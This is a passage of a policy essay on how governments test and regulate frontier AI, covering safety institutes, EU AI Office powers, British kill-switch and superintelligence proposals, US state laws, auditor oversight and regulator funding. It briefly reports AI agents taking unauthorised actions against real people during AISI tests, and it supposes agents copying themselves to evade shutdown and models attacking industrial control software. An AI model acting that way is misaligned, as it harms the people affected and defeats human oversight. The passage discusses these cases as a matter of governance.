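The main objection to secrecy is that outsiders cannot check unpublished findings. They were able to compare AISI's and CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 because both institutes published them. A minister who reads only the conclusion of a weak test will not notice its faults. An official can also quote only the convenient parts of a secret report, and outsiders cannot point out what was omitted.

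Developers' secrets also make findings hard to check. In an assessment commissioned by Anthropic and published in November 2026, METR estimated that the company's models had improved in one year by as much as would previously have taken two. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with writing code, though with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors. The company was about to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. The estimate may well be right, and Anthropic's reason for the redactions may be honest, but investors and governments have to take both on trust.

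An institute can publish its results while keeping its methods secret. AISI reported how often Mythos Preview completed its simulated attacks, but did not include instructions that criminals could follow. An institute can also withhold details until the developer has fixed the fault, and show the classified parts to reviewers with security clearance. These measures answer most of the case for the June halt, though they would not satisfy an official who wants to hide a model's abilities altogether. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* contrasts AI with cars, which government researchers crash into walls before sharing the data with the public. The comparison is a little unfair, because crash data do not help anyone cause a crash, but it is fair about the scores, which buyers of AI could use as car buyers use crash data.

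### Distance and closeness

In November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that officials at the centre, by then called CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This fits the plan reported in October to move three senior staff to the White House, but a single anonymously sourced report is limited evidence, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

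Critics of the arrangement want testers to be independent of politicians because they fear that the White House could alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. The testing body's director lasted four days, so its staff do not need an explicit order to see that reporting an unwelcome result is risky. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, adds that treating safety as a national security issue favours secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

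Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The British case partly supports them. AISI has no more power over developers than CAISSI, but Leung's double role gave it direct access to the prime minister. The Mythos decision shows what can happen to a testing centre without such connections.

Closeness to developers carries the risk of capture, in which a public body comes to serve the companies it is supposed to watch. AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak has since become a senior adviser to Anthropic. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* records that the official committee reviewing the appointment agreed he had made numerous decisions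 affecting the AI sector as prime minister. A parliamentary committee chair was also concerned when Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying job, according to a letter published by the UK Parliament.

None of this shows that AISI softened a finding. It has published embarrassing results, including those of its own failed test in July. But the November letter is weak evidence of independence from ministers, since Burnham agreed with it and asked for its publication. A better test would be whether AISI published a finding that a prime minister wanted to keep quiet.

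Private auditors are more independent of politicians, but not necessarily of developers. Reuters reports that companies agreed under the White House's safety accord to hire external auditors by the end of 2026. The Associated Press notes that developers can limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them. ARI (2026) and other campaign groups therefore asked the Senate in September to require independent audits.

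Testers can work closely with decision-makers and still have some protection from them. A director with a fixed term and a legal right to publish could brief the president every week. Those protections might have saved Burns's job and prevented the June halt, but they would not have made anyone pay attention to the tests of Mythos. For that, the Department of Commerce would have needed a duty to publish its testers' findings, except anything an attacker could use, and to explain why it had followed or rejected their advice.

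## Legal powers to inspect and stop AI systems

AISI and CAISI can only advise developers, and their governments can do more only if the law allows it. Some laws let officials ask for documents, and others would let them stop a company from training a model. Officials need more knowledge to use the stronger powers.

### What officials need in order to use each power

The mildest power is to demand information. Using it takes few staff, but they have to know what to ask for. Officials who asked the developer of the hypothetical water-plant model whether it had any safety concerns would get only reassurance. They would learn more by requesting the records of every test in which the model attacked industrial control software. People who have worked for a developer are more likely to know that such records exist.

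A power to demand access to a model is useful only to a body that can run its own tests. Legislation can improve that access, for example by entitling testers to a version without safeguards, but the government still has to find the testers. If it has too few, it can instead require independent verification, in which a body outside the developer's control checks the developer's safety claims. Officials then do less testing themselves, but they need nearly as much skill to recognise a bad check as to do a good one.

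Fines require evidence that will survive an appeal. A minister can act on AISI's advice that a model is probably dangerous, but a court will want to know which duty the company broke, and the company will hire experts to challenge the test. The enforcer therefore needs complete records, tests that others can repeat, and lawyers who understand both.

To delay or forbid a release, officials need to work fast, because they may have only weeks to decide. They also need a standard to apply, so that they can tell the developer what would change their minds. For an open-weight model, the last useful time to act is before its release, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

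The power to halt training is the hardest to use. Officials first have to know that the training is happening, so they must either monitor large data centres or rely on developers to tell them. Then they have to predict what an unfinished model will be able to do, which is difficult because even finished models surprise their developers. After ordering a halt, they have to check that the company stopped and did not move the work to another country.

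### The European Union's AI Office

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Developers must keep technical documentation on these models. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce any "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

Suppose the water-plant model is on sale in Europe. The office might receive a formal alert about the danger from its scientific panel, a group of up to 60 independent experts. The office can start with a "structured dialogue", in which the developer may offer to fix the problem. It can also formally request the documents that the developer must keep under the Act, and anything else it needs to judge whether the company is complying. The Commission can fine a developer that gives a false or incomplete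 answer.

If the documents are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself. It can demand access through the developer's ordinary interface or deeper technical access, including to the source code, and it can appoint outside experts to run the tests. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it.

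A developer that refuses any of this, or breaks the underlying rules, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20bn could owe up to €600m. Developers can appeal to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

These powers are strong but mostly apply late. The Act has no approval step before release and no express power to halt training. It does require developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will count as one of the most powerful, so the office may hear of a model during training. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

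The office's own capacity is modest. In 2025 it had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as technical experts, and much of their work did not concern frontier models. That year the Commission invited bids for about €9m of outside help with assessing risks such as weapons, cyber-attacks, manipulation and loss of control. This is about an eighth of AISI's annual spending. Contractors can supply skills that the office lacks, but some of the firms able to test frontier models also work for the developers.

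The office could not punish anyone before August 2026 and used the time to prepare, mainly by producing a code of practice. Developers can sign the code, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the Act. Most leading companies signed it, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories promise to send the office a safety report on each of their most powerful models and, in most cases, to bring in independent evaluators. The office should therefore receive a lot of information without demanding it.

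The Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the Union's law on online platforms, suggests that fines will come slowly. It opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed a fine two years later. A frontier model would be obsolete by then. A fine might still deter the next offence, but the office will have to rely on information requests and structured dialogue to change a model while people are using it.

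### Britain's missing bill and the October clause

Labour won the 2024 British election promising binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. Keir Starmer's ministers planned to turn the developers' voluntary agreements on pre-release testing into legal duties, but they repeatedly delayed the bill and the plan lapsed. Westminster Brief reported that when an MP complained in May 2026 that voluntary commitments were not enough, a minister pointed to existing rules on the use of AI, new powers over chatbots and AISI's expertise. None of these governs a developer's decision to release a frontier model.

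Burnham's government was no keener to legislate at first. Narayan said in the autumn that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the power supply and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model there. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought this overstated. A developer that trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, but that is different from a ban. British copyright law also does not stop a company from training a model in California and selling it in London.

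On 12 October Narayan changed his tone and promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that he would amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with serious AI incidents and near misses. The bill, which updates the security duties of essential services and their suppliers, had been in Parliament since November 2025. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, complained in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers. She feared that even the duty to report incidents might fall on the victims, such as power companies, instead of the companies whose models had attacked them.

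The government tabled its amendment a week later. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help ministers find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and further regulations and a consultation are to follow.

Commentators disagree about how far the clause goes. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a very broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, make them test their own models and punish those that refuse. On this reading, the bill could cover a model's developer as a critical supplier if an energy company used the model. In *Cyber security*, Miller, whose company HelmGuard monitors AI agents, describes a much narrower power for the government to gather information after a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent has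 caused an incident. Companies would report near misses only voluntarily, despite what Narayan had promised.

The two accounts may be compatible, if Smith describes the most that ministers could do and Miller describes what would prompt them to act. Either way, the clause affects developers through the essential services that use their models, so it is a poor substitute for a right to test a model before release. The government also seems unsure what it wants the clause for. When Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked the minister for an example of what it would cover, he said he might have to reply in writing.

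Smith objects that the government introduced the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, which left Parliament about a day to examine it. This is a good objection because so much depends on regulations that ministers will write later. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) shows that Lord Clement-Jones had already tried, in the September debates, to remove another power in the bill, which lets a minister change the rules on consultation and parliamentary scrutiny for codes of practice.

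In September, ministers were considering going further, with powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). To use such powers well, they would need test results before any harm occurred rather than an investigation afterwards.

### Switching systems off

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed letting a minister shut down data centres or individual AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs and the campaign group ControlAI supported the plan, but the government did not endorse it. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, operators would have to install shutdown equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. After an incident, they would have to reduce the risk and set up monitoring before restarting.

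The drills are the best part of the proposal. A data centre running a misbehaving agent may also serve hospitals and banks, and an operator that has never practised will not know how to stop the agent without cutting them off. The plan also asks the government to give as much notice as possible, so that the operator can challenge the order in the High Court. That protects the operator if the minister is wrong, but an agent may need only a few hours to copy itself to other machines.

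One of the emergencies defined in UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) requires reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system has caused or contributed to a compromise of a computer network. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, argued that the amendment would also help if someone were developing superintelligent AI in Britain. This emergency would not cover development that had not yet led to a compromise, though the minister might have other grounds to act. Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the Lords in September.

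Sobel has since introduced a separate bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that the bill defines the banned systems as those able to seriously damage national security by displacing or getting round human authorities. Officials could hardly confirm that ability safely in a finished system, so the bill would also have them monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs someone might use to build one. It is a private member's bill, and few of these become law without government support.

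Britain can only switch off machines on its own territory. If a model runs in an American data centre, a British order could at most stop people in Britain from using it. Mark Boost, head of Civo, a British cloud company that sells an alternative to foreign providers, told ITPro in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that reliance on foreign technology gives other countries a kill switch over Britain.

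### The committee's ten gaps

In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for Growth*, the most complete British proposal so far. It asks for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Developers had told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But according to a summary by SCL, a society for technology lawyers, the companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

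The committee lists ten gaps in British safeguards, some of which limit what the state can know. Britain has no statutory power to access models, no independent verification of developers' claims, and no compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses. Whistleblowers also have too little protection, and former employees described contracts and financial pressures that discourage staff from speaking up. An employee's warning may be the only way a government learns of a model that a company uses internally and never offers for testing.

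Other gaps concern what the state can do. The committee found too few controls on training, testing, internal use and containment, and no compulsory, independently scrutinised safety assessment before a company deploys a high-risk system. It also found no power to restrict or halt unsafe development, and too few safeguards for models that cannot be recalled once released. Arrangements for liability and compensation are also inadequate. The remaining gap of the ten is that nobody has defined which harms are unacceptable or how much risk is too much, and without such a definition a regulator could not justify stopping anything.

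The committee proposes a new regulator, separate from AISI, to fill most of these gaps. The regulator could require independent verification, pause high-risk training and tests, delay or forbid deployment, and suspend a service if nobody can control its risks. A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply the evidence, and the regulator would enforce the result.

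This division of labour is sensible, but the power to pause training would have limited reach. Although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, most frontier developers are American. Britain would have to rely on its power to keep their models off the British market, and using it would deprive British users of those models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI in which developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. Smith blames regulatory friction. But Britain had no law on frontier models, so something other than such a law must explain its 7%, and the European figure is only four percentage points higher. These figures are weak evidence that a frontier law would deprive Britain of many models.

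Burnham would rather start with an international agreement, which he wants from Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. It could bind the countries where developers train their models, which a British law cannot do. But those countries would have to consent, and the American president opposes binding rules. The committee wants ministers to publish their aims for the presidency within three months, and insists the negotiations must not delay safeguards at home. A domestic law would also give British negotiators an example to offer other countries, as the AI Act has done for the European Union.

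### Should the tester also be the enforcer?

Some in Parliament oppose keeping the adviser and the enforcer separate. Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments in the Lords on giving AISI statutory powers. Lord Birt wanted a single Office for Cyber Resilience to replace a fragmented set of regulators and cover more than the bill's 12 infrastructure sectors, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. The government rejected the single regulator.

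Combining testing and regulation in one body would require fewer specialists, and Britain has very few. A separate regulator would need staff who can read a test result critically, and it would probably hire them from AISI. A single body would also avoid losing information in a hand-over, because its lawyers could ask its testers which results were shaky. If a developer plans to release a model in three weeks, two organisations exchanging formal letters may use up one of those weeks. The EU AI Office combines the two roles, as does the US Food and Drug Administration in its own field.

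Keeping AISI separate from enforcement protects the candour of engineers who see its testers as colleagues. If AISI could impose fines, a company's lawyers might stop engineers from speaking so openly. An enforcer also has reason to test for breaches of the law and neglect new dangers, because only breaches lead to a case. AISI should be free to spend six months studying a danger that no statute mentions.

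AISI's own testing is another reason to keep it separate from the regulator. In July 2026, its tests led AI agents to take unauthorised actions against real people. If the regulator is to control dangerous testing, as the committee wants, it will have to control AISI's testing too, which it would not do well if the two were the same body.

On balance the committee's design seems better, provided that the regulator does not try to build a second AISI. The regulator could order a developer to give access, and AISI could do the testing, with a legal duty to pass on serious findings. Developers would be somewhat less candid with AISI, knowing that it could not keep a grave danger confidential. But AISI would fail at its main task if it learned of such a danger and told nobody with the power to act.

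### American state laws

In the United States, only the states have legislated. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that includes the results of those assessments and describes the role of outside evaluators. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

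Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency, within 24 hours. The law protects employees who report catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1m for each violation, which is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company with a turnover of $20bn.

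New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to handle these reports, and allows penalties of up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's.

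Both states can therefore require information from companies and seek fines, but they can do little else. Neither can demand a model for testing or stop a release. These limited powers suit the states' capacity, since an emergency office doesn't need a laboratory to receive an incident report, but the office cannot easily tell whether the report is complete. A company that publishes a false safety framework breaks California's law, but the state would need a whistleblower or an independent test to find out.

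### Licensed auditors and the new Congress

The Great American AI Act, a draft by Obernolte and Trahan, would require frontier developers to have their models audited by a licensed private body, called an "independent verification organisation". According to Transformer, CAISSI would move out of NIST but stay in the Department of Commerce, and would license and oversee the auditors. Developers would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations.

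A non-binding audit can still be useful. A company that ignored a written warning and then caused harm would struggle to defend itself in court, and its insurers and customers might also read the warning if they could get it. But the draft does little about the danger that a frontier developer is moving too fast, beyond improving the record of who was right.

The draft had not become a formal bill by July, and it had little chance of passing in that Congress because most Democrats thought its provision to override state laws was too broad. Its drafters have since tried to pass parts of it separately. One part, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would order a study of whether CAISSI should leave NIST and whether it needs more authority. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

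Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate in November 2026, according to Wiblin, a podcast host who wants Congress to slow AI development. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so in the new Congress four Republicans would have to join the Democrats. Wiblin thinks this is possible and names Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn among the Republican senators who have pushed for action on AI.

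President Trump can veto any bill Congress passes. To override him, Congress would need two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would have to vote against their own president. Wiblin expects that a bill mild enough to win them over would often be too weak to matter.

Smaller measures have better prospects. Wiblin sees strong support in both parties for making companies protect their models' weights from Chinese theft, and some signs of support for whistleblower protection, compulsory incident reports and shutdown powers. A provision is also harder to veto when it is part of a defence or spending bill that the government needs. Such a bill is the most likely route to more money for CAISSI. That funding would not compel developers to do anything, but it would have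 to come before any law that did.

Congress can also demand information. From January, Democrats will chair the committees of both houses, which can call company staff to answer questions under oath. Wiblin would ask which models the companies are training now and whether they have left embarrassing safety tests unpublished. These are good questions, but a committee would need technical staff to recognise an evasive answer, and CAISSI's experts report to the president, not to Congress.

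### Who checks the auditors?

Private auditors are an imperfect substitute for government testing of frontier models, although they can pay higher salaries and developers would bear the cost. An auditor paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient, as does an institute that depends on the developer for access. The auditor may also get too little access to do the job. The British committee heard that independent evaluators have no guaranteed access, and developers can withhold the evidence an evaluator finds most useful, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's report.

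Government testers can do some things that auditors cannot. They can use classified knowledge of weapons. They can compare the models of rival developers, whereas an auditor may have promised each client to keep its secrets from the others. They can also test a model that nobody has paid them to test, such as an open-weight model from a Chinese company that ignores American auditing rules.

They can also check the auditors, which may become their most important job. A licence shows that an auditor was competent when it applied. To find out whether it still does careful work, somebody has to repeat some of its tests. In 2002, after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, Congress created a public board that inspects the firms that audit listed companies by examining a sample of their audits.

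A small institute could check auditors by repeating a random sample of their audits. Suppose an auditor carelessly passes ten models in a year, and the institute repeats each audit with a probability of one in five. The chance that it repeats at least one of the careless audits is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, yet it would repeat only two audits on average instead of ten. The institute would still need the skill to notice the carelessness, and the auditor would have to face a penalty when it did, such as losing its licence.

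Other rules could reduce the auditor's temptation to go easy on the developer. The regulator could choose the auditor itself, instead of leaving the choice to the developer, and pay it from a levy on the industry. It could also forbid the auditor to sell the developer other services, and publish the results of its own repeat tests. Under the American draft, the auditor would still need the developer's contract more than the developer needed the auditor's goodwill, so keeping auditors honest would depend mainly on CAISSI's inspections.

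CAISI is badly placed to oversee private auditors with its current funding and no protection from the White House. An administration that dismissed the centre's director within days could also press it to license a friendly auditor or drop an awkward one. A law that creates private auditors must therefore also strengthen the public body that oversees them, by funding it to repeat the auditors' tests and by preventing the president from removing its director at will.

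## Paying for the existing regulators

Licensed auditors would examine a few frontier models. Most people come across AI elsewhere, when a bank decides on a loan, a hospital reads a scan or an employer sifts job applications. The Joint Committee on Human Rights says in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that British law applies to AI mainly at the point of use and puts responsibility on users rather than designers. Most of the AI in use therefore falls to sector regulators. A lender that treats borrowers unfairly answers to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), whether a person or an AI system made the decision.

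### What an institute's tests leave out

A safety institute tests what a model can do in general, but these tests provide little evidence about whether a particular use of it is safe. Relins and Birks (2026) explain why in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, using policing as an example. A face-matching tool has one task, so its makers can measure how often it is wrong, and police forces can learn from each other's experience with it. A general-purpose model can draft an email, summarise a witness statement or sort reports of children at risk, and each new use takes only the effort of writing a prompt. There is often no agreed standard for a good summary, and a summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true.

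The paper is a preprint and probably overstates the difficulty. A force that uses a general model only to sort calls into five categories can check a sample against the right answers. But the force or its regulator must do this, because AISI doesn't have the calls.

Sector regulators also need people who know how their sector works. In February 2026 Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights for *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026). She described a system that the tax authority used to find people who were claiming child benefit after leaving the country. Of the people it flagged, 63% had not left permanently. Some had come home over the land border from the Republic of Ireland, and others had never taken their flight. Finding these errors took somebody who knew how people travel and could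 check the records against what the claimants had done, because testing the software alone would not have revealed them.

Regulators also need lawyers. The EHRC supported an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because facial recognition software failed to recognise him. He could not have afforded the case alone. Some problems come from how people use the software. Stephenson cited a Home Office report that found false matches of up to 9.9% for black women in one police facial recognition system. Better training data might reduce that rate, but police in London had also chosen to use live facial recognition more in areas with larger ethnic minority populations.

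### The £10m fund

In March 2023 the British government published a White Paper that set out five principles for AI, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and redress. Existing regulators were to apply them, as a bishop noted at a UK Parliament hearing. The Equality and Human Rights Commission broadly supported the plan but warned that it would fail if the regulators did not get enough money, Computer Weekly reported.

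In February 2024, the government offered regulators £10m to build their AI skills. That year it also asked thirteen of them to set out their approach to AI. Split equally among the thirteen, the £10m would have given each about £770,000. If a specialist costs £100,000 a year with overheads, that would pay for fewer than eight specialists for one year.

The House of Commons science committee judged in May 2024 that the sum was clearly too small, especially compared with what leading AI developers earned in Britain. Gilbert + Tobin's *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* reports that the regulators had told the committee they were well placed to deal with AI. The committee was less sure, and welcomed a government review of whether the regulators needed new powers. It also asked the next government to report to Parliament every quarter on how well the approach was working.

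The EHRC said it had received nothing extra for applying the principles. Local Government Lawyer's *Equalities watchdog expresses concern at its limited ability to respond* reported that the EHRC would use them in its planned work but had no plans to write dedicated guidance on them. In 2025 the government promised to discuss regulators' future AI needs with them before its spending review. Stephenson said the government never had this discussion with the EHRC.

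The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, received funding from the government's Regulatory Innovation Office to study how to widen its "sandbox", a scheme in which companies develop a product with the regulator's advice. This work may prevent some harm by catching mistakes early, but it mostly helps companies that have come forward. A regulator also needs money to investigate the ones that have not.

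### What three regulators have

Ofcom, the communications regulator, told the committee that it employed around 100 technology experts and around 60 experts in AI and machine learning, but did not say whether the two groups overlap. Ofcom estimates that its internet safety rules alone cover about 150,000 online services, which is about 2,500 for each AI expert. Andrew Breeze, one of its directors, said the pace of change was a challenge that Ofcom was "resourced to meet".

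William Malcolm of the ICO gave no staff numbers. He said his office could always do more with more money but worked within what it had. The ICO has gained new legal powers to compel witnesses and to demand technical reports on an AI system, which a third party writes at the provider's expense. These reports partly make up for a shortage of specialists, but the ICO still needs staff who can judge the reports.

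The EHRC is in by far the worst position. Its budget was set in 2012 at £17.1m, which was then the minimum it needed to carry out its legal duties, and has stayed there since, with a small rise expected for 2026/27. Stephenson called this a 35% cut over ten years, presumably after inflation. The commission also took on new work in that time, such as gender pay gap reporting. AISI's budget is almost four times the EHRC's, although the EHRC covers discrimination by every employer and service provider in Great Britain.

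### Waiting and seeing in finance

Financial regulators have more money than the EHRC, but critics say they have done little with it. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury of a "wait-and-see approach" to AI. About 75% of British financial firms were already using AI, according to *Regulators and govt are ‘not doing enough’ to manage AI risks* (Sagar, 2026).

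Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026) reported that the committee wanted the FCA and the Bank to run stress tests for AI. In a stress test, the regulator describes a bad event and firms work out how it would affect them. For example, several banks' automated trading systems might sell the same bonds within a minute. The market could fall even if each system had passed its own bank's checks, because the danger comes from many firms acting alike. Only a regulator that sees all the firms is well placed to test for this danger.

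The committee also wanted the FCA to explain, before 2027, what consumer protection rules require of firms that use AI and how well senior managers must know their own systems. Some firms wanted this too. They said unclear rules were having a "chilling effect" on their more ambitious uses of AI, according to The Stack's *Is regulatory opacity chilling AI adoption in financial services*. The regulators had not used their new powers to examine the AI and cloud companies that supply the banks.

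In its defence, the FCA says its rules already cover AI. David Geale, one of its executive directors, told the inquiry that individuals at a firm were "on the hook" if AI harmed consumers. UK Parliament's *AI in financial services* (2025) records that the formal replies to the committee appeared on 16 April 2026. The FCA has a point, since a rule against misleading customers does not need rewriting for every new technology. But the threat of punishment works best on managers who know what they are supposed to do, and it does nothing about a market shock that no single manager caused.

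The regulators have since shown more interest. The FCA opened an online "observatory" showing how more than 200 organisations use AI in finance, though this may help firms more than it protects their customers. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned of risks from frontier models, and its governor, Andrew Bailey, called for more international cooperation in testing them, the Cyprus Mail reported. But testing frontier models is a safety institute's job, and it would not replace the stress tests that MPs wanted from the Bank.

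### Who should pay

Ofcom and the ICO, which were fairly comfortable with their resources, raise much of their money from the organisations they regulate. The EHRC, which was less comfortable, depends on a government grant. Three cases prove little, but the pattern makes sense because a regulator that can charge an industry for new work doesn't have to compete with hospitals and schools for the money.

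| Method | Stability | Independence | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| General taxation | Changes with each spending review | Ministers can starve a regulator that embarrasses them | Taxpayers |
| Levy on regulated firms | High, since the whole sector shares the bill | Less reliance on ministers, more lobbying by firms over cost | Firms, and in part their customers |
| Fee for each application | Rises and falls with the number of applications | The regulator has a reason to keep applicants happy | The firm that wants approval |
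| Fines kept by the regulator | Very low | The regulator has a reason to chase lucrative cases | Firms that break the rules |

Application fees suit medicines because a company cannot sell a new drug until the regulator has approved it. They don't suit most AI, because Ofcom, the ICO and the EHRC cannot approve or refuse an AI product in advance, so there is no application to charge for. An employer, for example, can start using a chatbot to screen candidates without telling any of these regulators.

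Fines are the worst way to fund a permanent team. A regulator might collect £50m one year and nothing the next, and it would be tempted to neglect harms that lead to small penalties. Letting it recover the cost of a successful case is safer, because it then gains nothing from a larger fine.

A levy is the most promising of the four options for AI work in a sector that already has a register of firms. Suppose a regulator wants £20m a year to audit AI systems, about a third of AISI's planned budget. It oversees five large firms with a turnover of £10bn each, 50 medium-sized firms with £500m each, and 1,000 small firms with £5m each. Their combined turnover is £80bn, so a levy of 0.025% of turnover would raise the £20m.

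| Firm | Turnover | Each pays | Group pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (5) | £10bn | £2.5m | £12.5m |
| Medium (50) | £500m | £125,000 | £6.25m |
| Small (1,000) | £5m | £1,250 | £1.25m |

The regulator could exempt the small firms and avoid sending 1,000 invoices. The rate would rise to about 0.027%, and a large firm with a turnover of £10bn would pay roughly £167,000 more, bringing its bill to just under £2.7m. Cost alone is therefore a weak objection to a programme of this size.

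A better objection is that the fee is unfair, because it is based on turnover, which reflects how much a firm can pay more than how much risk it creates. A small company that lets a chatbot give pension advice might need more supervision than a large one that uses AI to sort its post, yet the small company pays £1,250 and the large one £2.5m. The regulator could charge more for riskier uses, but firms would then have a reason to describe their systems as harmless, and the regulator would need more auditors to check.

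The levy also doesn't charge the model's developer. If all 1,055 firms rented the same faulty model from one American company, the firms would pay for the whole investigation, with nothing from the developer. Parliament could make developers contribute, but it would first have to put them under some regulator's authority. The EHRC oversees public bodies as well as companies and has no register of paying firms, so general taxation is probably the only realistic source for most of its budget.

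### Many regulators, a shared unit or one

Even with more money, the government would still have to decide which body should employ the specialists. Britain has at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, defended this arrangement in a House of Lords debate in June (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He wanted existing regulators to apply common principles and balance them against their duties on growth and innovation. Their great advantage is that they already know their industries.

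Lord Holmes, who secured that debate, takes the opposite view. In *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now*, he writes that many regulators without AI expertise "look like no competent regulator at all". The regulators' remits also leave gaps. Breeze told MPs and peers that some AI chatbots and image generators did not fit squarely within Ofcom's online safety powers. In evidence published by UK Parliament, another witness said that education regulators had no explicit responsibility for technology in schools.

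The middle course, a unit shared by the regulators, is an old idea. In 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethics, concluded that Britain did not need a new AI regulator but that the existing ones would struggle without guidance from a central body (Legal Futures, *Standards committee backs AI “regulatory assurance body”*). Policy Connect's *An Ethical AI Future* goes further and proposes a national centre, set up by law, to bring the regulators together, fill gaps and make sure they have enough money.

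Regulators need fewer specialists in total if they share them, because they are rarely all busy at once. Suppose each of 13 regulators needs four AI testers on average, with a monthly standard deviation of three. To be safe, each might employ ten, two standard deviations above its average, or 130 in total. A shared unit would need 52 testers on average, and if the regulators' busy periods are unrelated, the standard deviation would be 3 × √13, or about 11. The unit could then offer the same margin with 52 + 22, or 74 testers.

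A shared unit saves less when one event makes all the regulators busy at once, which may happen often with AI. When Meta launched its personal agent Muse in Britain, the competition, data protection, financial and communications regulators all issued statements on it, coordinating through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which they run together. Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that Meta changed Muse's terms to make them fairer to British consumers, so existing regulators can get results from a large developer. But reading a contract is much easier than testing a model, and in a case like this all four regulators would want the shared unit's testers at the same time.

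In a September 2026 report, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI regulator. It found the law "patchy and confused" and said that developers had far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the new body would test AI systems, approve high-risk uses in advance, order dangerous products off the market and write compulsory codes of practice. It could also order a remedy in an individual case without ruinous cost to the person affected, which would have helped the Uber Eats driver. Its role would be much broader than that of the frontier regulator the business committee proposed in November.

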